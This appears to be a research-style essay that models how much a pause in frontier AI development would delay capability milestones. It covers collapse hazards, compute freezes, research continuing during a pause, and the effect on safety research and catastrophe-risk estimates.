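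Gan therefore tracks both the delay to the endpoint and the largest delay to any milestone, which equals the full length of the pause. The largest delay matters to a country with a rival, because the rival could overtake it at any capability level. A 12-month pause would use up a 12-month lead even though it delayed the endpoint by only 5.2 months.

For the same reason, a later pause delays the endpoint more. A 12-month pause delays it by 8.5 months if the pause begins ten months into the 18-month stretch, and by 11.5 months if it begins one month before the end.

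Nobody knows how long the stretch will last. Gan reports that forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model have medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A one-year pause at the start delays the endpoint by 8.1 months if the stretch lasts nine months, but by only 1.4 months if it lasts 3.6 years. A slow takeoff might also mean that research capacity was growing more slowly than the model assumes, so more of the delay would remain.

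### Expected effective delay

Now suppose the pause may collapse. Let e(t) be the effective delay from a pause that stays in force for time t. Its slope,

e′(t) = exp(gt) / (exp(gT₀) + exp(gt) − 1),

shows how much effective delay each further moment in force adds. In Gan's scenario, the slope is 0.35 at the start, so the first month delays the endpoint by about 11 days. The slope rises to 0.52 after one year, 0.69 after two and 0.95 after five. Later months count for more because developers have more compute by then. Stopping them for a month in year five prevents much more research than stopping them for the first month.

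A pause that may collapse at time T and has nominal length L produces an effective delay of e(min(T, L)). The average of that delay is the integral for expected calendar delay with each moment weighted by e′(t):

∫₀ᴸ e′(t) S(t) dt.

The calculation assumes that developers return to full speed as soon as the pause expires or collapses. The next table shows delays in years, using Gan's growth rates and an illustrative collapse hazard of 0.3 per year.

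| Nominal length | Expected calendar delay | Expected effective delay | Effective delay as a share of calendar delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.86 | 0.37 | 43% |
| 2 years | 1.50 | 0.76 | 50% |
| 5 years | 2.59 | 1.66 | 64% |
| 10 years | 3.17 | 2.22 | 70% |
| No end date | 3.33 | 2.39 | 72% |

Doubling the length of the pause from one year to two doubles the expected effective delay, even though the pause becomes more likely to collapse. The second year adds only 0.64 years of expected calendar delay to the first year's 0.86.

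The marginal effective delay is e′(L) × S(L), the weight times the survival curve. At a hazard of 0.3, extending a very short pause by a month adds 10.8 days of effective delay, compared with 11.8 days for a 15-month pause and 10.9 for a 30-month pause. For about the first two and a half years, the rise in e′(L) offsets the fall in S(L), while the marginal calendar delay falls from about 30 days to 14. After that, the fall in S(L) outweighs the rise in e′(L), and at five years an extra month adds only 6.4 days of effective delay.

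In general, the marginal effective delay rises as long as

g × (1 − e′(L)) > h.

In Gan's scenario, the left side is about 0.45 per year at the start of the pause. If the hazard is higher than that, then from the beginning each added month gains less than the one before.

A five-year pause at a hazard of 0.3 has an expected effective delay of 19.9 months. Putting its average duration of 2.59 years into the formula for e gives only 17.7 months, which is too low because longer pauses retain a larger share of their duration as effective delay.

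For long pauses, uncertainty about growth rates has a limited effect because developers can make up at most 18 months of the delay. A five-year pause at this hazard therefore has an expected effective delay of between 1.38 years and 2.59 years, the expected calendar delay. This range holds for any rate of compute growth, as long as the pause prevents the capability from being built. For a one-year pause, the expected effective delay could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.86 years.

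The table also assumes that stored compute doesn't change the hazard, although it may make a collapse more likely. With the rising Weibull hazard used earlier (k = 2 and the same average collapse time), the expected effective delay of a five-year pause is 2.0 years instead of 1.66, because collapse is less likely in the early years. If stored compute instead added to a constant hazard of 0.3, the expected delay would be less than 1.66 years.

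### Stopping the growth of compute

If compute stops growing during the pause and then resumes its old growth rate from the same level, developers have no extra compute to help them catch up, so every milestone arrives late by the full length of the pause. A partial freeze preserves some of that delay. The table shows the delays in months for an endpoint 18 months away, assuming that compute again doubles every six months after the pause in all three cases.

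| Compute during the pause | Delay from a 12-month pause | Delay from a 60-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | 12.0 | 60.0 |
| Doubles every year | 8.4 | 46.8 |
| Doubles every six months | 5.2 | 43.0 |

For a five-year pause at a hazard of 0.3, a complete freeze raises expected effective delay from 1.66 to 2.59 years, while halving the hazard without a freeze raises it only to 2.38. For a two-year pause, the freeze roughly doubles expected effective delay, from 0.76 to 1.50 years, while halving the hazard raises it to 0.89. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a shrinking response window, and a freeze would also stop that shrinking, at least to the extent that compute growth causes it.

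Under a freeze, chip companies would lose sales and might lobby harder for repeal, which could raise the hazard. AI companies couldn't expand their services to customers. And if companies kept building chip factories, production could surge when the freeze ended and undo some of the gain.

Compute growth might slow even without a freeze, since companies that can't train better models have less reason to buy chips. Gan's model omits this effect, because its compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. The size of the effect is uncertain, since companies would still need chips to serve customers.

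Limiting research after the pause could also preserve the delay. At full speed, Gan's developer uses half of its compute for capability research. After a 12-month pause, it has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original path with one-eighth of the new total. A rule that held research to one-eighth at the restart, and in the same proportion afterward, would delay every milestone by exactly 12 months. The rest of the compute could go to customers or safety research.

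Such a rule would help only after a planned expiry, because probably nobody would enforce it after a collapse. If every completed pause led to a slow restart of this kind, and the rule always held, the expected effective delay of a one-year pause at a hazard of 0.3 would rise from 0.37 to 0.79 years. The delay from a five-year pause would rise less, from 1.66 to 1.97 years, because few pauses of that length reach their planned end. But the rule would have to stay in force for the 18 months of development after the pause, which is longer than the one-year pause.

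### Research that continues during a pause

The calculations so far assume that the pause stops all progress in capability, but a real one probably wouldn't. Even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, they could still pay an outside firm to generate training data, or save customers' conversations to train on later. The AI Futures Project suggests forbidding both and using auditors and protected whistleblowers to check compliance.

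*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for research that continues on a smaller scale. Halving the share of compute that goes to research, from 50 percent to 25, delays the endpoint only from month 18 to month 22.1, because research has diminishing returns to compute. Half the research compute still supports about 71 percent of the original speed, and one percent supports a tenth.

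If a tenth of research continued during a one-year pause, the effective delay would fall only from 5.2 months to 4.8. For a five-year pause, it would fall from 43 months to 33. Research capacity would grow 32-fold over the five years, so by the end a tenth of it would exceed the full capacity at the start. Developers would reach the endpoint in month 51, with the pause still formally in force. A long pause therefore needs much stricter limits on research than a short one.

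Lifland estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks would cause a delay of two to three days. In Gan's model, a complete six-week halt 18 months before the endpoint delays it by 15 days. The difference also suggests that leaks matter, since other research continues when a company postpones only one run.

Peter Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. These estimates apply to ordinary conditions. Nobody has measured how fast algorithms would improve during a pause, when researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

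Suppose capability depends only on *effective compute*, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Compute grows fourfold each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold, and compute accounts for 56 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If a one-year pause stops algorithmic progress but not the growth of compute, developers make up 56 percent of the year as soon as they can train again. The other 44 percent, or 5.3 months, remains as effective delay. The table extends this calculation to the top of the range, for a capability that developers cannot reach as soon as the pause ends. Delays are in months.

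| What a 12-month pause stops | Delay if efficiency triples each year | Delay if efficiency grows 60-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| Growth of compute | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Both | 12.0 | 12.0 |

If the low estimate is right, stopping chip growth preserves slightly more delay than stopping algorithmic research, but if the high estimate is right, stopping algorithmic research preserves three times as much delay as stopping chip growth. A pause that banned large training runs but let both chip growth and algorithmic research continue would delay a distant capability by little more than the time needed to carry out the runs it had prevented.

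This accounting leaves out AI's contribution to research and treats algorithms and compute as independent, though testing a new algorithm usually takes compute. Gan's model does not measure algorithms separately but counts them as part of capability, which does not change during a complete pause. The two approaches give similar delays for a one-year pause if efficiency triples each year, but this is partly a coincidence.

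### Delay to the endpoint or time for safety work

Delay to the endpoint is the right measure of some harms of a pause, such as the deaths Bostrom counts while people wait for better medicine. If that medicine depends on the endpoint, a one-year pause makes them wait about five months longer. An argument against pausing that counts a full year of these deaths would overstate the harm.

Calendar delay is a poor measure of the time available for safety research, because the same delay can produce very different amounts of research. In Gan's scenario, a developer normally gives 5 percent of its compute to safety research. Half of what it learns about safety comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of its safety compute.

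Under those assumptions, the table compares three ways of using a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month stretch. Each delays the endpoint by 5.2 months. The last column gives the number of months the same safety learning would take at the normal rate.

| Use of compute during the pause | Rate of safety learning during the pause | Total safety learning by the endpoint, months |
|---|---|---|
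| No pause | | 18.0 |
| All compute serves customers | 0.5 times normal | 17.2 |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent | Normal | 23.2 |
| Safety research also gets the compute freed from capability research | 2.16 times normal | 37.1 |

If all compute goes to serving customers, developers reach the endpoint knowing slightly less about safety than they would have without a pause. They learn at half speed for twelve months, then finish the remaining work in 11.2 months instead of 18. However, they know more at the early milestones. Moving the freed compute to safety research more than doubles what they know by the endpoint.

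The same difference appears in Gan's estimates of catastrophe risk. The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If each pause starts at its best time, a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety lowers the risk by 55 percentage points, while a 12-month pause that gives all compute to customers lowers it by 12 points.

These risk figures depend on the assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan fits it to the AI Futures Project's judgment that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. At a quarter of that productivity, the pause devoted to safety lowers the risk by only 21 percentage points.

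Gan also considers the case where safety research produces nothing. A one-year pause at the start then lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because developers later move through the dangerous capability levels faster and spend less time at each one. A one-year pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the world spends that year with a more dangerous model. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that moving faster doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

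A month of safety research may also be more useful at some times than at others. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. Bostrom expects researchers to make moderate progress until the dangerous system exists and they can test it. He then imagines several weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown. On that view, one month after the system is ready could be more useful than several months before, and a pause that came too early would mostly add the less useful months.

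Gan's calculations give only modest support for waiting. If safety research stays equally productive and its results remain useful for stronger models, an immediate pause is best. If its productivity triples over the 18 months and half of the knowledge loses its relevance, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. These calculations use the slow restart described earlier, so they don't include the extra endpoint delay that a later pause gains when developers return to full speed.

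The best measure of a pause meant to make AI safer is probably how much useful safety work developers complete before each dangerous capability arrives. Measuring this requires more information than counting months, but governments could observe some of it, such as how much compute goes to safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions, so that they have less reason to use the compute for secret capability work.

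Governments need calendar time to pass laws or build an inspection agency, and extra compute may not speed up that work much. A one-year pause gives them a full extra year before the next milestone if that milestone is about to arrive, but about five extra months before the endpoint.
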